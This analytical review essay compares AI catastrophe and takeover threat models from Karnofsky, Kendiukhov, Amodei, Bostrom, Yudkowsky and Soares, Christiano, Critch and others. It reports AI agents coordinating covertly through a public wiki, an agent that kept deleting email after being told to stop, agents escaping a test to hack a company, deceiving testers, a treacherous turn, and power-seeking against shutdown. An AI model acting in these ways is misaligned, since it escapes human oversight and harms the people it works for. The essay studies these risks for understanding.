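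Events since 2022 support Karnofsky's view that AI systems could coordinate. He suggested they could do so by opening email accounts. In 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had used a public wiki as a shared message board (Ortutay, 2026, *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*). Karnofsky also expected scattered incidents of AI systems causing trouble, and thought the world would keep using AI regardless, which has been right so far. None of this supports his premise that the systems would share a goal of overthrowing humanity. Vishal Misra, a computing professor at Columbia University, told Ortutay that OpenAI's agents communicated because their training had rewarded them for it.

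Another objection is that people would have AI on their side as well. Karnofsky replies that a balance of power among companies and governments does not help if their AI systems have more in common with each other than with their owners. This is true, but it depends heavily on AI systems everywhere joining in. If only one developer's copies turned hostile, other developers' systems could help find and stop them, and the hostile copies would be outnumbered. Karnofsky's case is therefore strongest if different companies' AI systems are likely to go wrong in the same way at about the same time.

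### Kendiukhov's incompetent defenders

Karnofsky's copies go to great trouble to hide, but *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* (Kendiukhov, 2026) suggests that they might not need to. "ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence, but the AI systems in the post are only slightly above human level in the fields that matter. They can do original science but cannot rapidly improve themselves. Kendiukhov also believes that superintelligence would kill everyone, but argues that people might not survive long enough to face it.

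Kendiukhov criticises the stories researchers tell to explain the danger of AI, such as *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of how AI might take over. The AI in these stories has to be brilliant because the people opposing it are at least fairly sensible. He thinks the writers are trying to persuade sceptics who expect a competent response. He would rather know what a moderately intelligent AI could do to a civilisation that handles new technological threats badly.

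In Kendiukhov's main example, AI systems and human sympathisers work together on a deadly virus. The research is slow and needs many experiments, and some of it appears in public blog posts. The people who are worried can't stop it, and those who could are busy, believe the danger is exaggerated, or are taking part. Kendiukhov also imagines a government official ordering a company to switch off its safety filters because they hurt industrial competitiveness, and a developer leaving out a safety technique because it would raise costs by 2%. What he calls low competence therefore includes many decisions shaped by competing interests.

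Kendiukhov offers five incidents as evidence. One is the coding mistake that trained an OpenAI model to write obscene text while the researchers slept. Two others happened at Meta. Kendiukhov reports that the director of alignment at Meta's Superintelligence Labs connected an AI agent to her real email account and it began deleting messages. It continued when she tried to stop it, and she had to run to her computer to shut it down. Another agent at Meta posted an answer without approval, and an employee who acted on its bad advice accidentally gave colleagues temporary access to sensitive data.

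In the fourth incident, Amazon's cloud business acknowledged that malicious instructions could make two of its coding tools run certain commands without human confirmation. In the last incident, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, said in an interview that he had written a memo calling the company's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing its secrets. He said the human resources department told him his concerns were "racist" and "unconstructive", and OpenAI later fired him.

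The evidence for these incidents varies in quality. OpenAI published its own account of the coding mistake, while Aschenbrenner's story is one side of a dispute with a former employer. None of the five caused large harm, but they show that people at leading AI companies make elementary mistakes with AI, even people whose job is to keep it under control. They are weak evidence that the world would read about a deadly virus on a blog and do nothing.

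A better test of Kendiukhov's view is how people respond after a failure that everyone can see. The AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* describes an untested update to Grok, the AI model built into the social network X. After the update, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and produced violent abuse for hours. X briefly took it down and then restored it, and millions of people kept relying on it for facts. Offensive text is much less serious than a virus, and people react more strongly to deaths. But the 737 MAX is only partly reassuring, since regulators didn't ground it until after a second crash.

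In *Slopworld 2035*, a story on the Effective Altruism Forum, AI that is *less* intelligent than people destroys humanity through hype, overconfidence, greed and anti-intellectualism. Kendiukhov's later claim that scenarios of extreme incompetence seem not to exist at all is therefore an overstatement.

### Would the damage stop AI first?

A reader of Kendiukhov's post raised a good objection to the idea. Without recursive self-improvement, AI gets better only as long as research laboratories and chip factories keep working, and these depend on much of the rest of the economy. A world that handles AI incompetently may suffer a disaster big enough to disrupt the laboratories and factories long before it suffers one big enough to kill everybody. In the reader's example, AI is good at hacking and bad at writing secure code. Scams, viruses and faulty programs make the internet almost unusable,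 people go back to paper, and chip production mostly stops. AI development then stops too, and a large part of humanity survives.

Another reader answered that AI systems would keep becoming more competent as the chaos grew, until they were just able to take over. This assumes that development would continue through the chaos, which the objection denies. A stronger reply is that existing chips keep working when factories close. Karnofsky's first population of AIs needs only the hardware that trained it, electricity, and people or robots to maintain the hardware. Without new chips, though, it would be much harder for that population to grow into the billions.

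The objection is a reason to think extinction is less likely, but it does little to rule out a global catastrophe. A disaster that ended chip production and made the internet unusable would itself be a global catastrophe, since hospitals, banks and food distribution all depend on computers.

A smaller disaster can frighten organisations into being careful, as some people hope, but NASA's managers took their near misses with the O-rings as evidence that they didn't need to be more careful.

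### Amodei's botnet forecast

In September, Amodei (2026) made a much more specific prediction in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, an AI company. Amodei wrote that a swarm of agents with the same level of misalignment but greater abilities could have done catastrophic damage. He worried that in 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to seize control of the whole internet through a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked devices that an attacker controls remotely), and he put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars.

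Amodei was forecasting what a swarm could do, not saying that one would do it. The damage he mentions is at the top of the range of large harm, though he expects the scale to increase if AI becomes more powerful without the necessary safeguards. He also has a commercial interest in the subject. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down when Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. That interest is a reason to check his forecast against other people's views, but it does not make the forecast wrong.

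Criminals have built large botnets for years without advanced AI. 字母榜's *阿莫迪所说的“僵尸网络”到底有多恐怖？* (2026), a Chinese article about the forecast, reports that a program called Mirai infected more than 65,000 devices on its first day in 2016 and over 600,000 at its peak. In March 2026, American, German and Canadian authorities acted against four botnets that together had more than three million devices, mostly cameras, video recorders and Wi-Fi routers. TechSpot's *The rise of mega botnets weaponizing hacked devices for internet-scale attacks* describes a botnet of Android TV devices that grew from 74,000 in 2023 to over ten million before Google dismantled it. Even at its largest, it contained well under 1% of the devices on the internet.

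Many security specialists doubted that AI could close so large a gap. In *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026), Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify said that taking over the whole internet would be expensive and nearly impossible because it consists of so many different networks and technologies. But Rahul Madduluri of Doppel, another security company, said that swarms could already cause many billions of dollars in damage by compromising a few widely used software providers. This is easy to believe, because in 2024 an accidental fault in an update from the security company CrowdStrike grounded flights and disrupted hospitals and banks around the world.

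Computing power is a more serious obstacle. Ordinary botnets cost little to run, but Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told Sabin that an AI swarm also needs a model and hardware to run it on. A company that sells access to a model can cut off the swarm, and attackers using a freely available model still have to pay for the hardware. Lee called this "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Ortutay that today's best models need huge data centres, and that few places in the world could host them.

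However, a swarm could run in one data centre rather than on the devices it hijacked, and direct millions of cameras and routers from there, as human criminals do from a laptop. Trend Micro, a security company, described a lone criminal who used AI to move the control system of a working botnet in six minutes, doing only 11% of the work himself. The files that described the whole operation came to about five kilobytes. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of new technology, suggested to Ortutay that a swarm could rent computers from a cloud provider, where its developer could not switch it off. The provider still could, so the limit Lee describes is real, but it works only if the provider realises who its customer is.

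Defenders can use AI too, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, expects it to be one of the best defences against AI that people build carelessly or misuse. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point* gives the usual reply, that attackers need to succeed only once while defenders must succeed every time. This fairly describes a single break-in, but keeping control of the internet would be much harder, because the swarm would have to hold millions of devices while defenders studied its methods and repaired the flaws it used. The defence would be very uneven, though. Ortutay notes that a company like Google could strengthen its systems against such attacks, while schools, hospitals and water treatment works can take years to install repairs.

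Some of the criticism of Amodei supports the view that ordinary organisations are dangerous. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne who also advises OpenAI on risk, told Ortutay that the Hugging Face hack was an example of negligence rather than a super-capable AI going rogue. If so, an existing model and a careless company were enough to cause a break-in at another business.

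Amodei's window runs from March to September 2027. It will be hard to tell afterwards whether he was right, because a year without a takeover could mean that no swarm was capable of one, or that developers kept a capable swarm under control. Dhamani also asked what "take over" would mean in practice, and Amodei has not specified a number of devices or a length of time.

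## The view that superintelligence is the decisive danger

A swarm of AI agents that seized millions of routers would still face engineers who could study it, cut its power and try something else if their first idea failed. Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares worry most about an opponent that would leave nobody able to try again. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, and Yudkowsky and Soares, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), make different versions of an argument that needs five premises:

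1. People can build an AI system far beyond human ability.
2. Current methods do not reliably give such a system the goals its developers want.
3. Most other goals, in a system that capable, conflict with human survival.
4. The system could win that conflict.
5. Humanity would not get a second attempt.

Bostrom is less sure of this conclusion in his book than Yudkowsky and Soares are in theirs. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a university's reconstruction of his argument, presents existential catastrophe as "a plausible default outcome" of an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky and Soares think it close to certain. Their organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes the same case in *The Problem*, where its research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments intervene aggressively and soon.

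A 90% probability is high for an argument with five premises, because each premise would have to be about 98% likely, given the ones before it. Someone who gave each premise only an even chance would arrive at about 3% for all five, which is still high enough to make superintelligence the greater danger when measured by expected deaths.

### The case for the premises

MIRI uses the board game Go to show that human ability is not a ceiling. In about a year, Go programs went from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. A later program, AlphaGo Zero, started with no knowledge of the game and surpassed every human player in three days without seeing any human games. MIRI adds that transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and that a company can often give an AI ten times the computing power by connecting ten times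 as many chips, while the width of the birth canal has limited the size of the human brain. This is good evidence against a ceiling, but it is less informative about politics or war, where a program can't play itself millions of times and find out immediately who won.

The claim about goals is based on how developers train AI systems, which is by automatically adjusting a neural network until its outputs score well, rather than by writing goals into it. MIRI argues that this controls how the system behaves in training but doesn't determine what goals it has. MIRI's analogy is natural selection, which favoured humans who passed on their genes but gave them, among other things, a taste for sugar and fat. That taste once led people to nourishing food and now leads them to junk food. The analogy shows that a training process can produce goals that stop serving its target when circumstances change.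 But most people who like sugar still feed themselves and raise children, and the analogy doesn't show how far an AI system's goals would diverge from the target of its training.

The argument that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be deadly draws on two of Bostrom's theses. His *orthogonality thesis* holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a superintelligence need not care about people. His *instrumental convergence thesis* holds that systems with very different final goals will pursue similar intermediate ones, because more resources and less interference help with nearly any goal. A superintelligence whose only goal was to calculate digits of pi would have a use for all the computers and electricity on Earth. It would also have a reason to get rid of humans, who might switch it off or build a rival. Some optimists reply that it could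 gain more by trading with us, since even a party that is better at everything can profit from trade with a weaker one. MIRI answers that it could replace us instead, as people replaced horses with cars.

Sienicki and Sienicki accept that power can be useful for many goals but deny that every capable AI must seek it, since whether it does depends on the system and its constraints. MIRI thinks the tendency to seek power comes with the ability to finish long projects. In a world full of surprises, a system with that ability has to keep finding ways around obstacles, and a person who wants to stop it is an obstacle. The disagreement depends largely on whether developers can build a system that persists through technical difficulties but lets people stop it. MIRI has a plausible reason to think this is hard but hasn't shown that it is impossible.

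Bostrom explains why there would be no second attempt with what he calls the *treacherous turn*. In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his book, he imagines years in which driverless trucks and military drones cause occasional accidents, and engineers prevent more of them by making the systems smarter. People conclude that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a far more capable system in a sealed environment and release it because it behaves well, but it had cooperated only while it was weak.

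A system with good goals and a system waiting for a chance to act on bad ones would both pass those tests. Adler's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* illustrates the problem with the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999 because engineers on Earth could only approximate the conditions it would meet. NASA later landed another probe in the Martian arctic, but nobody would be around to apply the lessons of a failed superintelligence.

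This assumes that the first AI to attempt a takeover would succeed. A weaker system might try too early and fail, which would give people a second chance. MIRI doubts that they would use it well. AI systems' first attempts to deceive their testers were clumsy, and some observers concluded from this that deception was nothing to worry about.

### Decisive strategic advantage

To win, a system would need what Bostrom calls a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. In *Superintelligence 7*, a reading guide to the relevant chapter of his book, Katja Grace (2014) explains that whoever held such an advantage might use it to form a *singleton*, a single decision-making agency at the top of the world order.

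The leading project's advantage depends on how far ahead it is and how fast capability grows. Bostrom's historical examples suggest that leading projects are usually a few months to a few years ahead. A project with a six-month lead would be about 1.4 times as capable as the runner-up if capability doubled every year, but 64 times as capable if it doubled every month. The argument therefore depends heavily on very fast progress.

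Even an enormous rise in AI ability need not give anyone a decisive advantage. Grace notes that AI systems could together be far more capable than humanity while different people controlled different copies. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* describes the advantage as relative, so a technology sufficient to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It adds that domination may be much harder than destruction, so a system could do catastrophic damage without being able to rule what was left.

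In a dissent he contributed to Grace's guide, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that new technologies normally spread because their owners gain more by selling them than by hoarding them, and that a small group with a lead still does research more slowly than the rest of the world combined. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete everyone else. That would make its work worth $10 trillion, about an eighth of the world economy in 2014. The required increase shrinks as AI developers get richer, since a company spending $100 billion would need only a hundredfold increase to reach the same figure.

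One reader objected that a conqueror doesn't have to outproduce the world if it can steal from it or take control of its armies. Christiano thought it more likely that others would confiscate an economically dominant firm's assets before it could seize theirs. This is a fair description of how governments treat firms, provided they notice in time what a firm has.

Bostrom also has to explain why an AI would use an advantage that people might not. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not conquer the world with them. It proposed international control of atomic energy instead. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* recounts that the plan collapsed when Stalin saw that the Soviet bloc could easily be outvoted. According to the article, Bostrom thinks many of the restraints on humans would not apply to an artificial system. People will rarely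 stake everything they have on a coin toss to double it, because losing everything hurts more than doubling helps. An AI that valued each extra unit of resources exactly as much as the last would take the bet at any odds better than even. There would also be no one like Arkhipov to refuse its orders. But the AI in this example has a particular kind of goal, and nobody knows whether a real superintelligence would have one like it.

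### What these authors think of ordinary organisations

None of them denies that ordinary organisations do great harm. In *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, a page on the website for their book, Yudkowsky and Soares bring up the 737 MAX crashes and Volkswagen's years of cheating on emissions tests. MIRI also expects what it calls "limited AI mishaps", such as bots spreading misinformation during a health emergency, or AI systems getting stuck in a loop with each other and slowing down the internet. It wants governments to be able to shut AI systems down partly for cases like these.

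Proponents of this view put superintelligence in a different class because it would be an intelligent adversary. MIRI argues that conventional technology "isn't an intelligent adversary in its own right", so society can be slow and still recover. For example, when regulators grounded the 737 MAX, the aircraft stayed on the ground. Boeing could lobby and conceal, but it did so through people with ordinary abilities, whom investigators could question and prosecutors could charge. Nuclear war fits this distinction poorly, because the people who started one might be ordinary and nobody could stop the missiles after launch.

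Because of their technical argument, Yudkowsky and Soares don't think any team, however well managed, could use methods like today's to build a superintelligence without causing a catastrophe. They think this would be true whether the team worked for a company or an army, in a democracy or a dictatorship. Better managers could run better tests, but they could not learn what they needed to know from them.

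They add that today's companies would probably fail to control superintelligence even if doing so were possible. MIRI's main example is OpenAI, which set up a team in July 2023 to work on the problem and admitted that it had no solution. OpenAI disbanded the team ten months later, after a wave of resignations. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, said the company had given it too few resources and cut corners on safety. Yudkowsky and Soares also accuse Anthropic of changing its voluntary commitments at the last minute when it could not meet them.

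MIRI doesn't believe that a generous government programme would do much better. Someone would have to find the few experts able to recognise a fatal flaw among many people with strong reasons to exaggerate the promise of their own ideas. Those experts would then need the authority to turn down every proposal, possibly for years. This shrewd account of how a well-funded organisation could fail would be worth taking seriously even if the technical argument were wrong.

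Corporate history can support the claim that companies would manage superintelligence badly, but it cannot show that even the best possible team would fail. That claim depends on the premises about goals and testing. If those premises are right, the useful thing a good manager can do is decline to build the system. A less cautious competitor could still build it, so MIRI wants a worldwide ban.

Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the fundamental danger of superintelligence is the power it would confer and how much easier it would make dangerous technologies to develop, whether or not it escaped control. On his view, superintelligence could be decisive even if it did exactly what its owner asked, and the character of the organisation that owned it would matter a great deal.

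### Whether intelligence brings power

Sienicki and Sienicki argue that exceptional cognitive ability doesn't by itself establish a danger of extinction, because a system's influence also depends on its autonomy, resources, authority and ability to coordinate with others. For example, a superintelligence that designed a weapon would still need to get it built.

MIRI asks readers to picture a superintelligence as, at minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at 10,000 times human speed. They would do about two hundred years of thinking every week. MIRI expects them to defeat us for the same reason a modern army would defeat an eleventh-century one. It concedes that technology would not advance 10,000 times faster, because some work has to wait for physical processes.

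Yudkowsky and Soares explain the delay with a shopping trip in *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*. The trip takes three hours, two of them on horseback. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the travelling to twelve minutes, but the hour in the shop remains, so the whole trip is only 2.5 times faster. The general rule, which engineers call Amdahl's law, is:

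speed-up = 1 ÷ (w + (1 − w) ÷ s)

Here *w* is the share of the original time that cannot be sped up, and *s* is how many times faster everything else becomes. If a tenth of a research project consists of waiting for experiments, thinking 10,000 times faster makes the project only about ten times faster, and the two hundred years shrink to ten weeks. Even if waiting were only one part in ten thousand, the project would be about 5,000 times faster, half the speed-up in thinking.

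Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a clever enough researcher would also shorten the wait for experimental results. It could find the answer in old data, run many quick tests at once, or build a device that works whichever theory is true. Engineers already behave differently when tests are expensive. Software developers try things and fix what breaks, while designers of space probes plan for years and pack in as many instruments as they can. The Human Genome Project used improved methods to map most of the genome in its last two years, and finished two years early and $300 million under budget.

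The genome project is evidence that people can shorten a bottleneck, but it still took thirteen years instead of the planned fifteen, which is far longer than a week. Einstein is a better example for their side. In 1911 he predicted how much the sun's gravity would bend starlight, and his figure was half the correct one. By 1915 he had corrected it through theory alone, four years before astronomers measured the effect during an eclipse. But he needed very little new data because astronomers had already observed Mercury for many decades, and one of his main reasons for trusting the new theory was that it explained an oddity they had found in the planet's orbit.

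Simulation might replace some experiments, as it did for AlphaGo Zero, which could simulate Go perfectly because it knew all the rules. But Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence* argues that accurate simulation of the real world needs a great deal of real-world data. The laws of physics are well known, but it is hard to calculate what they imply for a living cell.

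Labour is a further constraint. One reader of Understanding AI pointed out that a million fast AI systems could design a rocket much sooner than a human team, but somebody would still have to build and test it. AI also depends on people to drive delivery trucks and replace failing servers. An AI that killed everyone before it had robots to do this work would soon stop running, so it would have good reason to wait.

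In the meantime, a superintelligence could pay people to work for it, as Karnofsky's copies would, and employees often don't know what their work is for. According to Rodriguez's account of an interview, Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, predicts that superintelligent systems would invest heavily in robotics and create a robot economy within months, partly by converting car factories. By comparison, Ford's Willow Run bomber plant took about three years from the start of construction in 1941 to reach one aircraft an hour, even with wartime government support. Superintelligent managers would presumably be quicker, but Kokotajlo's estimate of months is a guess.

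The critics have shown that thinking faster does not bring a matching increase in power, but not that the remaining delay would be long enough for people to stop a takeover. A takeover that took five years might still succeed if nobody noticed it for the first four. Better estimates would help, but Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* argues that almost nobody tries to work out how long an AI of a given ability would need to develop a particular technology, or what resources it would take.

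### Small forces that beat large societies

In *Cortes Pizarro and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Kokotajlo also argues from history, describing three conquests in which a few hundred or a few thousand Europeans overcame much larger societies. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with around 500 men and brought down the Aztec empire in about two years. Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers and captured the emperor. Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, against opponents whose technology was nearly as good as his. Kokotajlo attributes their success to somewhat better technology and to experience of this kind of war and diplomacy, which the defenders lacked.

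Cortés began with about 500 men, but at the final assault on the Aztec capital in 1521 he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, so Spaniards made up roughly 1% of his force. The allies had their own reasons to fight the Aztecs, and the Spanish later broke their treaties with these allies and ruled the whole region. Kokotajlo thinks this reliance on allies makes the comparison with an AI takeover more apt, because a takeover might look like a war between human factions in which one side's AI advisers somehow end up in charge.

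The role of disease is harder to assess. Smallpox spread through Mexico during the war, killing soldiers and commanders, and the Incas had suffered an epidemic and a civil war before Pizarro captured their emperor. Kokotajlo argues that disease can't have reduced the defenders' strength by more than about 90%, which would still have left the Europeans hugely outnumbered, and that it did not help Albuquerque. His critics reply that a society that loses most of its people also loses its chain of command, so its power falls by much more than its population. They add that Albuquerque took trading ports rather than civilisations. After reading several histories of the conquests, Kokotajlo wrote in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* that his overall opinion had not changed.

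He also denies that he picked only the successes, arguing that three such conquests from one corner of Europe in one generation are unlikely to be luck. But other attempts failed. Albuquerque attacked Aden in 1513 and could not take it. Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and only four ever reached Mexico. The conquests show that a small force can sometimes take over a large society, especially a divided one in the middle of a disaster. They don't show how often an attempt would succeed, and they are precedents for conquest rather than extinction, since millions of descendants of the conquered peoples are alive today.

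Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque were only human, and Kokotajlo used their conquests to argue that an AI would not need godlike powers to take over, only a modest advantage in technology and cunning. If he is right, intelligence brings power more easily than the critics of Yudkowsky and Soares suppose, but an AI might not have to be superintelligent to take over.

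## Views in which harm comes through institutions, not one powerful system

Several researchers think humanity could lose control of its future without a fight, because companies and governments would hand decisions to AI a few at a time, usually for sensible reasons. Other researchers agree that AI will do most of its damage through institutions, but they expect institutions to adapt, as they eventually did to factories and cars. Neither group thinks the danger depends on one superintelligent system, but they disagree about whether the damage could become permanent.

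### Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh distinguishes *decisive* risk, the sudden catastrophe that Bostrom and Ord have in mind, from *accumulative* risk, the slow weakening of society before a final shock. She likens accumulative risk to climate change, in which no single emission does noticeable harm. The AI systems involved can be ordinary. Each damages only a few parts of society, but damage in one part can make damage in others worse.

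Her main example, "the perfect storm MISTER", is set in 2040. The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. By then, fake videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals have assembled household devices into botnets that can attack power grids, and small laboratories use AI to make deadlier pathogens. Democracies have adopted the mass surveillance once associated with dictatorships, so people censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth, and the world economy has split into American and Chinese blocs.

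Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts cut off essential services for billions of people, and the already unstable financial markets collapse. People riot, and order is much harder to restore because, after years of disinformation, they no longer trust each other or their governments. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks also start to fail. Governments are too busy with their own crises to organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

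The slow erosion can matter more than the attack. Suppose a country will get through a long blackout if at least one of four things holds up: emergency power, the payment system, public trust in official instructions, or help from abroad. If each has a 10% chance of failing, independently of the others, all four will fail one time in 10,000. If years of neglect raise each chance to 50%, all four will fail one time in 16, which makes the country 625 times more likely to collapse in the same blackout.

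However, Kasirzadeh's story is less gradual than her definition. She argues that a modest shock could bring down a weakened society, but the attack in her story blacks out three continents, which would make it by far the worst cyberattack in history. It is also hard to see why the collapse would be permanent. She considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is so interconnected that a local failure can spread everywhere, as COVID-19 did. This explains why a collapse might be global, but not why people could never rebuild, and the world recovered from COVID-19. Her scenario is much better support for a weaker version of her hypothesis, which she also mentions, in which the accumulated damage is catastrophic but not existential.

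Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that every feedback loop in such scenarios reinforces the danger and that nobody puts up meaningful opposition. This is a little unfair to Kasirzadeh, whose scenario includes citizens who resist surveillance and later riot. But in her account their resistance only makes things worse, because governments respond with more surveillance, whereas real opposition sometimes works. Jedlička also points out that people act on what they expect. For example, customers who fear that a bank will fail can cause it to fail by rushing to withdraw their money. Fear of powerful AI could therefore cause serious upheaval before the AI exists, which makes the future harder to predict but not necessarily safer.

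### Christiano on getting what we can measure

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano describes a slow catastrophe that could happen without riots or blackouts. Machine learning works by trying many things and doing more of whatever scores well, so it is most useful for goals that someone can score quickly. He contrasts persuading a person with helping them work out what is true, and reducing reported crime with preventing crime. A police force that used AI to improve its crime figures might succeed largely by suppressing complaints and hiding its failures.

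People would notice some of these problems and add new measurements, which AI would also learn to satisfy. In the end, society's direction would depend on what AI could measure rather than on what people wanted. Christiano thinks people would probably still become richer in absolute terms, but would lose their influence over the future.

One objection to Christiano's argument is that organisations pursued easily measured goals long before machine learning. Employees of Wells Fargo, an American bank, opened as many as 3.5 million accounts that customers may not have requested, to meet their managers' sales targets. Regulators fined the bank $185 million in 2016, and its chief executive resigned. If society can eventually discover and punish such misconduct, Christiano needs to explain why AI would make it worse.

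People have also long rejected absurd results from computers. In the early 1950s the mathematician George Dantzig used a new optimisation method to plan his own diet, and the first plan included 500 gallons of vinegar. He took vinegar off the list of foods and got a plan with 200 stock cubes a day. After several more attempts he went back to a common-sense diet.

In *Some thoughts on risks from narrow non-agentic AI* (2021), the researcher Richard Ngo attributes the existing pressure towards measurable goals mainly to economic and political competition, which raises the question of why AI would increase that pressure. Christiano replied that he wasn't predicting stronger competition. In his view, organisations that pursue measurable goals already tend to win because those goals are easier to pursue than others. He expects AI to widen that gap in ease, so that the same amount of competition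 does more harm.

One reply is that Dantzig could read the diet plan before he ate anything, whereas an AI system that runs a company's advertising may act thousands of times before anyone reviews the results. Christiano also describes a world in which AI does most of the important work, and no earlier technology provides a precedent for that.

These replies explain how AI could make the problem worse, but they don't show that it will. Language models have become much better since 2019 at acting on vague requests, which is some evidence that AI can also help with goals that are hard to measure. On the other hand, chatbots trained partly on people's ratings of their answers have learned to flatter their users, which is a small but real example of what Christiano fears.

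Christiano's replies to readers made his story sound less like an alternative to superintelligence. He said that AI capable of causing this sort of catastrophe would probably arrive only shortly before an explosion in AI capabilities. The period in which people were losing control but nobody was dying might last only about a year before AI systems took over by force. His median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

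### Critch's production web

Christiano's organisations pursue the wrong goals because those goals are easy to measure. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch blames competition more. In his story, technology companies sell software that helps managers make profitable decisions, and it works so well that managers automate most of their own jobs. Companies that refuse to use it fall behind. The most automated companies start trading mainly with each other because humans are too slow, forming a "production web" that can run without any outside supplier. Within a few years, most of their employees have retired on generous terms.

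Goods become very cheap, so it is hard to persuade a court that the companies are harming anyone. Regulators can't follow what the companies are doing, and even their boards can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely keeping them content. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the companies for basic needs, and the facilities are too well defended to shut down. The companies gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, until nobody can survive.

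Critch tells the story three times with different details but the same ending. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate and governments demand detailed reports from the companies, but countries with looser rules attract more business and grow faster, so the stricter countries relax their rules or fall behind. Critch compares the process to friends walking to a restaurant, who will get there whichever of them is in front, even if one wanders off for a while. Fixing or shutting down one company's AI would therefore not help much if others took its place. Critch wants developers to make each system safe, but also wants society to reduce the competitive pressure.

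The ending of Critch's story depends on misalignment as well as competition. A fully automated company whose AI did what its shareholders wanted could compete just as well as the others and spend its profits on human beings, and its shareholders would presumably want to survive. Critch's companies are different because their goals came from a training process that rewarded productive business practices, and nobody knows exactly what those goals are.

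A company's loyalty to its shareholders would not be enough to prevent large-scale harm. A factory's owners collect all of its profits but suffer only a small part of its pollution, which is why governments already regulate human-owned factories. The outcome depends heavily on whether governments would still be able and willing to step in.

### States and companies that no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give a reason to doubt that institutions would keep serving people they no longer needed. They first ask why states and economies serve people as well as they do. Part of the answer is that people control them directly by voting and choosing what to buy. The other part is that institutions need people. A company needs workers, who can leave, and a state needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers. This dependence is easy to overlook because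 no society has ever been without it.

People's ability to refuse orders can matter a great deal in a crisis. In August 1991, the leaders of a coup in Moscow planned to storm the Russian parliament, but officers of the elite units they were relying on refused to attack, and the coup collapsed. A government with automated forces would not need the cooperation of such officers.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that if AI replaces human labour and thought, institutions will have less reason to do what people want, and people will have less power to make them. Elections could continue, but a government that got most of its revenue from automated companies would have a strong reason to please those companies. Each weakened institution would also make it harder to repair the others. For example, voters might want the state to restrain the economy, but the state would depend on that economy for money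 and on AI for advice, and voters would get most of their news and entertainment from AI. Eventually, people might be unable to afford what they need to survive.

The argument requires AI that can replace people in most important jobs, which means roughly human-level AI throughout the economy. It does not require a sudden jump in ability or an AI that seeks power, and unlike Karnofsky's argument, it does not depend on the AI systems conspiring. It is therefore a serious attempt to show that ordinary organisations with human-level AI could cause an existential catastrophe.

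States that live on oil revenue are a partial test of the idea. Many of them give their citizens little say in government, and one common explanation is that rulers who don't need to tax people don't need to bargain with them. But Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil in 1969 and has remained one, so good institutions can evidently survive oil wealth. Norway still needs its people to teach, nurse and serve in the army, though, so it doesn't show what would happen if a state didn't need its people at all.

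Pensioners are a better counterexample. They do little paid work, yet rich democracies spend heavily on them, largely because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that the state still needs younger people, who would be angry if it abandoned their parents. We don't know whether votes would protect a population made up entirely of pensioners. That would depend on whether the organisations that count the votes, pay the pensions and command the police kept obeying the law when nobody could force them to.

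### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor believe that people can keep control of AI. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published in 2025 by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, calls AI a normal technology, meaning a tool whose effects depend on how people and organisations choose to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor also call electricity and the internet normal technologies, so they do not mean that AI is unimportant.

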